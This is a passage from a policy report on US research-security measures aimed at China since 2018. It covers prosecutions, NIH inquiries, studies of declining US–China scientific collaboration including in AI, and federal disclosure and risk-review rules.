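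A prosecutor could therefore no longer lose a case like Hu's just because NASA was happy with the research. But Varlan also acquitted Hu because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to deceive NASA, and *Kousisis* does not affect that reason. The Supreme Court also stressed that a lie must be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the decision, but left open how strict the test should be. Doubts about materiality ended the cases against Chen and Tao. The government would have a much better chance against someone who gave a false answer to a clear question on a grant application before the agency decided whether to pay.

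### The inquiries at the National Institutes of Health

Far more scientists lost their jobs through a separate effort by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. NIH had begun working on foreign interference in 2016, according to Lauer (2021) in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, although Thorp presents its letters to universities as a response to the China Initiative. In late 2018, NIH began emailing universities to ask them to investigate named faculty members. The usual allegation was that a researcher had an undisclosed position in China and was doing part of the funded work there.

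The universities treated the investigations as confidential personnel matters. NIH could not fire anyone, but it funded much of the universities' research, which gave them a strong reason to act. By June 2020, 54 of 189 scientists under investigation had resigned or lost their jobs (Mervis, 2020, *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*). By 2023, the figure was 103 of 246 (Mervis, 2023, *Pall of Suspicion*). Only one of the five scientists Mervis profiled in 2023 had successfully fought back, winning a large settlement from her university.

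*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count. By June 12, 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions about 273 of them. Of those 273 scientists, 122 had resigned or been dismissed, and institutions had kept another 57 off NIH grants. There were three criminal convictions, including Lieber's. New cases peaked in 2019, and a growing share begin with a disclosure by the scientist or institution.

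NIH found at least one serious violation in 236 of the 273 cases and none in ten others. Undisclosed grant support was found for 197 scientists and undisclosed talent awards for 140, which suggests that the inquiries were more than a search for clerical errors. Lauer, who ran the agency's outside grants, wrote that such omissions had led NIH to fund duplicate projects. The government recovered or reached agreements to recover $39.6 million, mostly without going to court.

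But these figures do not show how many scientists gave confidential research to China, because NIH defines a serious violation by what a scientist failed to report. They also come only from cases NIH chose to pursue, so the high rate is weak evidence about the other 448 allegations. Because NIH publishes only totals and universities keep their files private, outsiders cannot check whether a scientist whose career ended had hidden a second laboratory or misunderstood a form.

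### Theft, disclosure duties and ethnic profiling

The program's defenders could point to real thefts. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring to steal aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. That year another jury convicted a chemist, Xiaorong You, of stealing secret formulas for drink-can coatings to benefit a government-backed Chinese venture. Thorp himself cites an apparent theft of know-how from a Duke University laboratory working on metamaterials (engineered materials with unusual optical properties), which he thought intelligence agencies were right to pursue. These cases support prosecuting theft, but the law already allowed that, and Xu was in American custody before the initiative began.

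Agencies require researchers to disclose other jobs and grants so that they can judge whether a researcher has time for a project and whether someone else is already paying for it. Song Guo Zheng, an Ohio State University rheumatologist, went to prison in 2021 for lying on NIH grant applications while using the money to develop expertise for China. Thorp overlooked this case when he called Lieber's conviction the initiative's only significant one.

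Critics thought the government was punishing people for their origins. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants in the *MIT Technology Review* database were of Chinese heritage. At NIH, where the cases overwhelmingly concern China, about three-quarters of the scientists in the 273 cases described themselves as Asian. The agency attributes this to China's choice of recruits. That explanation is plausible, because investigators looking for ties to Chinese institutions would find many Chinese-born scientists even if they were fair. The imbalance cannot prove bias on its own. A better test would be whether the government pursued equally serious undisclosed ties to other countries as forcefully, but the published figures do not allow that comparison.

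The investigation of Hu is more direct evidence of poor judgment. Investigators kept looking for charges against him after their first suspicions proved unfounded, and the lead agent admitted that he had little experience with grants or university conflict-of-interest policies. In September 2021, 177 Stanford faculty members asked the Justice Department to end the China Initiative. Jim Gates, the president of the American Physical Society, asked the department to stop singling out one country and to let researchers correct old disclosures without penalty.

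Some officials later accepted part of the criticism. In a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She called this an unintended consequence and did not say that the agency had discriminated.

### The end of the program and attempts to revive it

After a review, the Justice Department announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. Matthew Olsen, head of the National Security Division, said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He promised closer supervision of grant cases and a broader strategy that also covered countries such as Russia and Iran. The department did not drop its roughly 2,000 open investigations, and Thorp doubted that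 changing the name would make much difference.

Republicans in Congress have tried to bring the China Initiative back. House appropriators sought to restore it in the fiscal year 2024 spending legislation, but the final version left this out. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a Justice Department program with similar aims, called the "CCP Initiative" after the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate did not pass it. Bloomberg Law still described the original program as "now-defunct" in January 2026.

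### What surveys found

In the largest survey of the scientists' reactions, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The results, published in *PNAS* in 2023, showed that 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues also report that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, but that figure combines the 51 percent who felt unsafe with the 21 percent who were unsure.

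Among respondents who had ever held a federal grant, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those, 84 percent feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than mathematicians and physical scientists to say they would avoid federal money, apparently because they were more afraid of doing research.

The sample probably overstates the problem, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's case, distributed the questionnaire through professional and alumni associations. Nobody knows how many people received it, and people affected by the initiative had more reason to answer.

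Two earlier surveys give some idea of how much this matters. In mid-2021, the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, and the University of Arizona contacted scientists at 83 universities and received 1,949 responses, a response rate of 6.8 percent. About half of the Chinese scientists feared government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of the others, and 42 percent said the initiative or FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay. A University of Michigan survey covered only five universities, but 32 percent of the 927 people invited completed it. In that survey, 59 percent of respondents did not feel safe and 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46 or 47 percent who had considered moving there in the larger survey.

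Fear was widespread in all three surveys, which Xie and colleagues call remarkably consistent, but the share of respondents thinking of leaving was noticeably lower in the survey with the best response rate.

### Who left, and why

Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues counted Chinese-surnamed scientists who published first from an American institution and later only from Chinese ones. About 1,060 made the move in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The paper says departures accelerated after the initiative began, which is true in absolute numbers, but the percentage growth slowed, from 49 percent between 2015 and 2018 to 40 percent over the next three years. Departures in engineering and computer science also grew more slowly after 2018 than before, rising from 196 to 298. Because the count relies on publication dates, some people moved earlier than it suggests, and the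 pandemic disrupted travel in 2020 and 2021. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the initiative itself caused a surge.

Individual cases give clearer evidence that scrutiny pushed some people out. ProPublica described Weihong Tan, a University of Florida chemist who returned to China after an inquiry into his undisclosed ties and developed a fast coronavirus test there. None of the professors in its article faced charges of stealing intellectual property. Thousand Talents had struggled to persuade leading scientists to return permanently and had settled for letting many keep their American jobs, an arrangement the investigations ended. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* had lost NIH funding for several years, and most of the 12 said the inquiries had harmed their research.

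The best-known departure in AI, that of Song-Chun Zhu, is harder to explain. Zhu led a computer vision center at UCLA before returning to China, where he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Xie and colleagues present his departure as part of an exodus caused by the initiative, citing an article on Chinese social media that thanked Donald Trump for sending such scientists home. That article is poor evidence of Zhu's own reasons. China was also offering senior AI researchers money, status and the chance to build an institute, which would have attracted some of them even without the investigations.

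Depending on their immigration status, scientists under investigation may have to leave the United States even if they want to stay. Hu, for example, lost his right to work, whereas a naturalized citizen in the same position could at least look for another American job. A visa refusal prevents people who have not yet settled in the United States from starting a career there, and surveys of existing faculty do not include them.

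Newer research offers better comparisons. Gross (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, examined four decades of doctoral graduates of all nationalities and provides a baseline, since many scientists leave without any investigation. The United States keeps some of the benefit of their work. After a scientist emigrates, the American share of patent citations to that person's work falls from 70 to 50 percent. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) compares US-based scientists who worked with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 with those who worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, and examines who left academia after 2019. This helps separate the effect of ties to China from changes that affected all scientists, but those who left academia may have joined American companies rather than left the country.

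Such comparisons have mattered more since 2025, when the Trump administration's cuts gave scientists of every background a reason to leave. Kaiser (2025) reported in *How Trump Upended Science* that two leading researchers at NIH's own laboratories were returning to China amid mass layoffs and limits on travel and purchasing. In a *Nature* poll that year, 75 percent of the American scientists who answered were considering leaving the country. That is higher than the 61 percent Xie and colleagues found among Chinese-origin faculty three years earlier, but the poll was open to any reader, so it probably attracted the most worried scientists.

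## US–China research collaboration since 2015 and the measured effects of its decline

Scientists who keep their American jobs may still stop writing papers with colleagues in China. The number of papers with authors in both countries rose for decades, then began to fall sometime between 2017 and 2020. Several research teams have tried to measure how the decline affected science in each country. Most found losses among the scientists with the closest ties to the other country, but none of the main studies covers AI separately.

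### Joint papers since 2015

The number of joint US–China papers grew at double-digit annual rates from 2005 to 2017, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a think-tank paper that favors continued cooperation. It cites federal data showing that the number peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and was down to about 45,000 in 2022. Data from Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, also show that joint papers fell by nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. Over the same period, American papers with EU co-authors rose by 21 percent and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled, so the United States was not withdrawing from foreign collaboration in general.

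The year US–China collaboration peaked is uncertain. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) used the same edition of the federal data but dated the first decline to 2020. Japanese government analysts found a 5 percent drop in 2021, the first in 28 years, according to ETO, a project that tracks research on emerging technologies. Collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, and the United States remained China's largest partner even after the decline.

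Part of the confusion about when collaboration peaked comes from mixing up the number of joint papers with their share of China's output. The share of China's papers with American coauthors peaked in 2017 and had dropped by 6.4 percentage points by 2023, according to an analysis of Clarivate data in Scientific American. Because China's total output was growing quickly, this share could shrink while the number of joint papers still rose. That number probably peaked in 2019 or 2020, although the Quincy Institute's figures point to 2017.

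The Quincy Institute estimates that in 2017 more than 20 percent of American papers with foreign co-authors had a co-author in China. It also estimates that just over 16 percent of China's international papers had an American co-author, which looks much too low. Data in Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, imply that China published about 140,000 international papers in 2018, and 55,000 joint US–China papers would be almost 40 percent of that.

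The two countries depend on each other most for their best work. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examined papers in the most-cited 5 percent of journals. About half of the Chinese papers had a co-author with a current or past American affiliation, and about a third of the American papers had a co-author with a current or past Chinese affiliation.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found that joint US–China AI research peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had authors from institutions in both countries. A summary in Ben's Bites put the previous year's figure at 134 of 4,497, so the number rose slightly while the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

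### How counting methods change the figures

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts an article as international if it lists institutional addresses in more than one country or economy. A professor with posts in Boston and Beijing can therefore produce an international paper alone. Authors' nationalities are not considered, so a paper by two Chinese citizens at the same American university is not international. When researchers gave up second appointments in China after 2018, some joint papers may have stopped counting as international even though the same people were still working together. Articles with incomplete addresses count toward a country's total but are often classed as neither domestic nor international.

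Analysts also differ in how much weight they give each co-author. An ordinary count treats a paper by one American and three Chinese scientists as one joint paper, while Aghion and colleagues credit the American side with a quarter of it. By their method, American co-authors accounted for 3.5 percent of Chinese researchers' publications in 2017 and 2.4 percent in 2021, while the European figure stayed at 2.4 percent. In top journals, the American share fell from 12 to 7 percent.

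Publication counts also depend on the database. Elsevier's Scopus lists 1.31 million Chinese publications for 2025. Future Campus' *US stumbles as China Strides Ahead in Research Collaboration Race* gives Clarivate's latest yearly total as 878,000, a count that includes only articles and reviews. Such a count misses much of AI research, because researchers in the field present some of their most important work at conferences.

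Analysts have no standard definition of an AI paper. They can classify papers by the conference that accepted them, by words in the abstract or by a database's topic labels. The Quincy Institute used Scopus topics and found that joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 percent over ten years. That label covers only part of AI, and some researchers may have moved to newer subjects with other labels. By contrast, the title of ETO's post on the 2021 decline presents AI as an exception. WIRED avoided the labeling problem by including every paper at NeurIPS, but that conference accepts only a small and unusually strong part of the field's work.

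### The science agreement of December 2024

The United States and China signed a scientific cooperation agreement in 1979, soon after establishing diplomatic relations. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement was close to collapse by the summer of 2024. The two governments renewed it that December, adding requirements for reciprocity, closer oversight of data and a binding way to settle disputes, according to the Quincy Institute.

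The State Department said that the renewed agreement covered only basic research and would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The exclusion did not ban joint AI papers, because the agreement is a framework for cooperation between government agencies, and professors never needed it to write together. It mainly helps projects such as the two countries' work on earthquake warnings, in fields where collaboration had held up relatively well. Joint papers on seismic imaging, for instance, rose by 42 percent over the decade that the Quincy Institute examined.

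### How difference-in-differences works

A fall in joint papers does not prove that research suffered, because scientists may find equally good partners elsewhere. Nor is it enough to compare a scientist's work before and after 2018, since much else changed in those years. Most of the studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They follow a group that the tensions affected and a similar group that they affected less, and subtract one group's change from the other's:

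Effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang, gives citation figures for two groups of American life scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China earned an average of 383.8 citations for each year's papers from 2015 to 2018, and 147.4 for each year's papers from 2019 to 2021. For those who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries, the average fell from 114.0 to 47.9. Both averages fell sharply because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. If the first group's average had fallen in the same proportion as the second's, it would have ended at about 161. The actual figure was almost 9 percent lower, a difference of −0.09 in logarithms.

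In practice researchers estimate the effect with a regression. In slightly simplified notation, Jia and colleagues use

Y(i,t) = β × Ties(i) × Post(t) + a(i) + b(t) + c(t) × X(i) + e(i,t)

where Y is the logarithm of scientist i's citations or publications in year t. Ties equals 1 for scientists with past Chinese co-authors and 0 for the rest, and Post equals 1 from 2019 onward. The term a(i) removes fixed differences between individuals, and b(t) removes changes that affect everyone in a given year. X(i) contains earlier productivity and ethnicity, whose influence may vary from year to year, and e(i,t) is what the equation leaves unexplained. The effect is β.

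These estimates depend on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the tensions. Researchers can't observe this directly. They can check whether the groups followed parallel paths beforehand, but something else may still have caused them to diverge afterward.

### American life scientists with Chinese collaborators

Jia and colleagues studied the effects of the NIH inquiries into foreign ties. Their affected group was 35,140 senior researchers who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 researchers who had published with people in other foreign countries but not in China.

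After 2018 the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by only about 2 percent relative to the second, but citations to all its papers fell by 10.5 percent. Work with Americans or with other foreigners did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations. The effect was no greater at universities with publicly known NIH cases than elsewhere, which suggests that scientists who were not under investigation changed their behavior too. Some of the 12 scientists the team interviewed relied on laboratories and machines in China or recruited students through their partners there.

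Citations measure attention as well as quality, so Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or whether other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. The two groups were also quite different to begin with, as their citation averages show. Without adjustments for earlier productivity and ethnicity, the estimated fall in citations is about 18 percent, so the result depends a good deal on how well those adjustments work. The team also reweighted the groups to make them more alike and again estimated a fall of about 10.5 percent.

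### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

Aghion and colleagues studied the same question for researchers in China. They used Scopus data from 2013 to 2021 to follow 23,662 researchers there who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones. They compared this group with 17,858 researchers in China who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. They treated the China Initiative, the NIH inquiries and the other American measures of 2018 as a single shock.

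Researchers in the first group published only about 1 percent fewer papers than expected, but their citations fell by 6 percent and their papers in top journals by about 9 percent. They found as many new co-authors as before, but these had weaker publication records than the Americans they replaced. Long-standing partnerships mostly survived, and the losses came mainly from new and recent ones. Chinese scientists whose American partners had usually been listed as last author, the senior scientist's place in many fields, published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals. The decline was small for those whose American partners had mostly played supporting roles.

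The number of top-journal papers fell about four times as much as the American share of the lost joint work would explain. Losing one American from a team of four reduced output by roughly a whole paper, rather than a quarter of one.

Aghion and colleagues use this ratio to estimate that China as a whole published 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of about 72,000. This estimate is much less secure than the main result. They measured a loss of 355 top-journal papers a year, around 1 percent of China's output in 2017, and reached the larger figure by assuming that the ratio for the researchers most dependent on Americans also holds for everyone else. The sample also leaves out scientists with both American and European partners, who had stronger records on average and might have adapted more easily. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that another study with a similar design found a much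 smaller effect.

### Students and citations

For *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues collected online CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. They date the start of US–China tensions to 2016, when hostility to China became prominent in the US presidential campaign. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than others to choose an American university, a relative decline of 15 percent. The drop was larger among those from top-ranked universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, and enrollment at Chinese universities did not increase. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

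Flynn and colleagues compared how often papers by teams in China cited American and British work. The share of references going to American papers fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, and by 3.2 points for recent papers among the most cited in their fields. American teams cited Chinese work about as often as before, relative to British teams. If citations are a good guide, Chinese scientists were making less use of new American research even though they could still read it.

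The effects on productivity differed between the two countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published about 8 percent fewer papers than matched colleagues, and 11 percent fewer in American journals. They were also 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. But China-based researchers who had relied on American science showed no significant loss compared with those who had relied on British science. This does not necessarily contradict Aghion and colleagues, who studied people with American co-authors, because a scientist who only cites American papers loses much less when relations worsen.

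The CV data overrepresent people with more publications, and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. The estimated productivity loss for ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States also rose between versions, from no more than 6 percent in the 2024 draft, which Fortune covered, to 8 to 11 percent in the 2025 revision. Studies also differ on when the effects began. Flynn and colleagues find effects from 2016, before the China Initiative, and attribute them mainly to a sense of hostility, while Jia and colleagues found no divergence until 2019. The two studies cover different people, but if the earlier date is right, the programs of 2018 may not account for the whole decline.

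Some evidence for perceived hostility is fairly persuasive. Productivity also fell among ethnically Chinese researchers with no measurable ties to China, and among those with non-Chinese first names, who were probably born or raised in the West. Enrollment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues also found that Chinese applications dropped at a university in a Republican-leaning state but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state, though two universities are too few to show much.

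### Funding and choice of topic

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* compares 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others. They also moved further from their usual subjects, as measured by the journals they cited. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the other group.

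Among scientists who changed topics, those with Chinese co-authors lost no more federal money than those without. Changing topics may have protected them, but scientists who can easily switch topics may also be better at winning grants anyway. The pattern did not hold for Asian scientists, early-career scientists or those in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. The result for high-risk fields is hard to interpret because the study defines them as fields in which an unusually large share of scientists stopped publishing.

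### Sensitive fields

Foreign collaboration on Chinese research has fallen less in fields with military uses than in health fields, even though security policy was meant to reduce it most in the former. Caroline Wagner, who studies science policy at Ohio State University, compared 27 fields using Scopus data. She found that between 2018 and 2025, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science, physics and chemical engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health fields.

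Wagner argues that scientists kept the partnerships they valued most and let weaker ones lapse, and that the restrictions therefore removed mainly the ties that mattered least for security. But her data cover foreign co-authors of every nationality, so a Chinese computer scientist who replaced an American co-author with a German one would not change her figures. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) provides some evidence of such replacements. It reports that China has recently overtaken the United States as the main partner of 14 EU countries on two-country papers in computer science and engineering. Such replacements would explain why Wagner found small declines in sensitive fields while the Quincy Institute found large ones in US–China work on neural networks and wireless technology.

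Wagner says her study cannot attribute any change to a particular policy. The number of fields analyzed varies within the paper (27, 24 or 20), as does the final year (2022 or 2025). She thinks the decline in health fields came mostly from growth in Chinese research in those fields. If so, the contrast between nursing and computer science may be weak evidence about the effects of American policy. Her findings are better evidence that China's computer scientists kept their ties to the world as a whole than that they kept their ties to the United States.

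Wagner also examined the wording of titles and abstracts in samples of about 9,000 computer science papers with Chinese addresses and 14,400 from around the world, published before and after 2018. "Jamming" became half as common in the Chinese papers while its use rose nearly fivefold worldwide, and "facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers. She suggests that scientists were choosing safer words, but the evidence is mixed. The synonym "face recognition" declined at almost the same rate in both groups, and "drone" increased far more in the Chinese papers. Overall, use of the military-sounding terms on her list grew faster in the Chinese papers than worldwide.

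### The pandemic, self-reliance and China's domestic growth

The pandemic cannot explain the results of Flynn and colleagues, whose data end in 2019. It is more likely to have affected those of Jia and colleagues, because two of their three later years are 2020 and 2021. Both groups of scientists they compared had foreign partners, but China's long border closure would have most affected those with Chinese partners. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap in citations appeared in 2019 and that excluding papers on COVID-19 did not change the result. Scientists with Chinese partners also lost more in fields that depend heavily on NIH money, which a border closure would not explain. They lost more in fields with much US–China collaboration too, but a border closure could have caused that.

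Both groups in Aghion and colleagues' comparison lived under China's pandemic rules, so the pandemic would bias the comparison only if it disrupted work with Americans more than work with Europeans.

China was also trying to depend less on foreigners. Its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 included a dedicated program for international cooperation in science and technology, but the two plans since then have had no separate section on it, according to a Quincy Institute brief. In 2020 the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The comparison with Europe accounts for much of this, because a general push for self-reliance should have affected Chinese researchers with European partners too. It does not account for pressure aimed specifically at the United States. The Quincy Institute reports that some Chinese research groups now choose to avoid American partners,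 which may explain part of the apparent effect of American policy.

The growth of Chinese science explains much of the fall in collaboration as a share of output. Wagner's figures imply that China's papers with foreign co-authors increased from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Their share of China's total fell from 23 to 18 percent only because purely domestic papers grew faster. This growth cannot by itself reduce the number of joint papers with Americans, so that decline needs another explanation.

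A stronger domestic base makes foreign partners easier to replace. In 2018 China's purely domestic papers received about 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their field and year, but by 2025 they had reached the average. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors received 1.7 to 1.9 times the average between 2018 and 2022, though stronger scientists are more likely to have foreign partners.

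The United States was losing its central position in science more generally. *Network Evolution and National Interests*, by Wagner and Cai (2026), measures how often a country links others that do not work together directly. The American score fell in all six fields they examined, and faster in computer science than in mathematics or physics. Britain's score also fell in all six, so the US–China dispute is unlikely to be the only cause.

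### Evidence from AI

The counts by Zhang and WIRED cover AI, and Wagner's study of wording covers computer science, but the causal estimates come mostly from other fields. Jia and colleagues studied only life scientists. Aghion and colleagues included computer science among 16 fields, but publications fell most in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. Flynn and colleagues' data covered students and researchers across all of science and engineering. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy* is somewhat closer to AI, since the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and the physical sciences.

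The effect in AI could be larger or smaller than these results indicate. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists lost most in fields where Americans dominated the leading journals, which would suggest a large effect in AI. But the effect could be smaller because an AI researcher can often download a paper's code and try the method the same day, whereas a biologist may need a partner's laboratory or patients.

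*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, is the main study of joint work in AI, and its title is its main finding. But strong researchers find it easier to attract partners abroad, a usual problem with such comparisons, so the study does not show how much an average team would lose by working alone.

Researchers' accounts suggest that academic ties between the two countries have weakened in AI too. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university in the United States said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, which fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that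 students from top universities were the most likely to stay away. WIRED's 141 papers show that joint work in AI continues, and Chinese researchers can still build on American work without an American co-author. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, featured in 106 Chinese papers in the same analysis.

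## Disclosure and risk review in US research funding since 2019

While prosecutors were charging scientists with hiding ties to China, funding agencies were still working out what scientists had to disclose. Between 2019 and 2026 the agencies built a system of grant rules under which researchers list their foreign ties and the agency decides whether to fund the project, fund it with conditions or refuse. Prosecution remains possible, but agencies can settle most cases without it.

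### The JASON report

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on sensitive matters. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) drew on both classified and public evidence. The group found enough verified cases of deception, coercion and theft to justify action, and thought the problem was getting worse, but it could not say how common such cases were.

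JASON proposed treating failure to disclose a foreign commitment as a breach of research integrity, with consequences similar to those universities already imposed for faking data or plagiarism. One of its examples was a professor who runs a federally funded laboratory in the United States and, without the American university's knowledge, a second laboratory abroad that does related work. The foreign laboratory may win grants with results it did not produce. Another example was a foreign student whose scholarship requires progress reports to a former mentor at home. JASON thought disclosure could make both arrangements manageable. The professor would have to show that the two projects did not substantially overlap, and the student's supervisor could decide what went into the reports.

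NSF had also asked whether some fields needed more restrictions. JASON thought tighter control was neither feasible nor desirable, and gave AI as an example. Researchers use AI throughout biology, chemistry, physics and engineering, so a restricted field would have no clear boundary. Restrictions would also reduce the number of people able to do the work. In 1995, American universities had roughly equal numbers of domestic and international full-time graduate students in computer science. By 2015, they had 12,539 domestic students and 45,970 international ones.

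### Presidential Memorandum 33

In January 2021, during its last week in office, the first Trump administration issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33), which made disclosure a requirement at every federal agency that funds research. Lead researchers must disclose their jobs, their other positions, all support for their research, and any foreign government program they have joined or applied to. An unpaid honorary title counts as a position. Support includes laboratory space, equipment and visiting students whom someone else pays. The university or agency can ask to see the contract for a foreign talent program. Agency officials who manage grants must make the same disclosures, as must peer reviewers, except that reviewers may leave out their research support. Penalties range from removing a person from a project to barring them from federal funding.

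The Biden administration kept the memorandum but tried to reduce confusion about the rules and fears of unfair enforcement (Ambrose 2022). The National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) told agencies to ask for the same information in the same way and to apply the rules without discrimination. It appeared in January 2022, a month before the Justice Department ended the China Initiative. In the foreword, Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, warned that policies that drove away foreign talent or fueled xenophobia against Asian Americans would do more damage than any adversary could. He also acknowledged that the guidance did not settle how agencies would use the information when deciding whom to fund.

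The common forms followed in November 2023. Before the agency decides, researchers certify on these forms that their answers are accurate. This should make a false answer easier to prosecute than it was in the cases of Anming Hu and Franklin Tao.

Under NSPM-33, universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding for two consecutive years must certify that they run a research security program, according to Binghamton University's *Research Security*. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences lists the program's four parts as foreign travel security, research security training, cybersecurity and export control training. About 400 universities exceed the funding threshold, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). The White House published guidelines for the programs in July 2024. More than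 a year later, the cybersecurity standards and the travel training were still listed as pending in *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) from COGR, an association of research institutions.

### Talent programs, training and foreign gifts

Congress put several of these requirements into law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act bars people who belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program from working as key personnel on federally funded research. The definition of such a program, which the Department of War (2026) reprints, has two parts. First, the program must reward a researcher, whether with cash, research funds, travel or an honorific title, in exchange for at least one of nine activities or obligations, such as transferring research without authorization, having to recruit others or conceal the arrangement, or being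 unable to leave except in extraordinary circumstances. Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organization based in one, or an institution or program on a Defense Department list.

A paid summer post at a Chinese university is therefore not malign in itself. But the nine kinds of conduct include having a conflict of interest or commitment that violates the terms of a federal grant. A researcher who gave a Chinese employer time already promised to an American agency might meet the definition without passing on any secrets.

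NSF applies the ban to awards made after May 20, 2024, and requires the lead researchers on them to certify every year that they do not belong to such a program. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) also requires key personnel to complete research security training in the 12 months before they submit a proposal. Universities must keep copies of foreign contracts in case NSF asks for them. Universities that have an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a language and culture center that the Chinese government funds, need a waiver to receive NSF money. The notice's requirements were due to start in October 2025, but a government shutdown delayed them until December 2, according to NSF's questions and answers on the notice.

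Universities with NSF grants must also report each year any gifts and contracts that total $50,000 or more from any one foreign source linked to a country of concern. They must file even if they have nothing to declare. Tuition that parents pay for their own child does not count, but a foreign scholarship does if it reaches the threshold.

### The Defense Department's decision matrix

The Defense Department issued its first department-wide matrix for reviewing proposals in June 2023. The current version dates from March 9, 2026, and was due to take effect by May 8, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026). Officials apply it to fundamental research proposals that the department has already selected for possible funding, and examine four aspects of each key researcher's record.

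| Factor | What rules out funding | What requires mitigation, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | Current participation in a malign program | Past participation, or a co-author who participates in one |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a patent on US-funded work first in a country of concern, failing to disclose a first filing elsewhere abroad, or sharing a patent with someone at a listed entity |
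| Listed entities | Doing the proposed research with a listed entity or its employees, or funding one | Affiliation with a listed entity, or a co-author who has one |

Mitigation means reducing the risk through steps that officials choose case by case. A researcher might take extra training, end a collaboration or refuse travel money from a foreign source.

The 2026 version of the Department of War's decision matrix shortened the period under review from ten years to five but raised the number of government lists from four to 13, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The law firm calls the attention to co-authors a real challenge for universities because many scientific papers have international authors who contributed very little.

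Suppose an American professor proposes a vision model small enough to run on a cheap drone and guide it without satellite signals. She holds an unpaid visiting title at a Chinese state university that is not on any of the lists. The same university gave her a small research grant, which ended two years ago. Three years ago she wrote a paper with a scientist at another Chinese university, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations subject to export restrictions. She has disclosed all of these ties.

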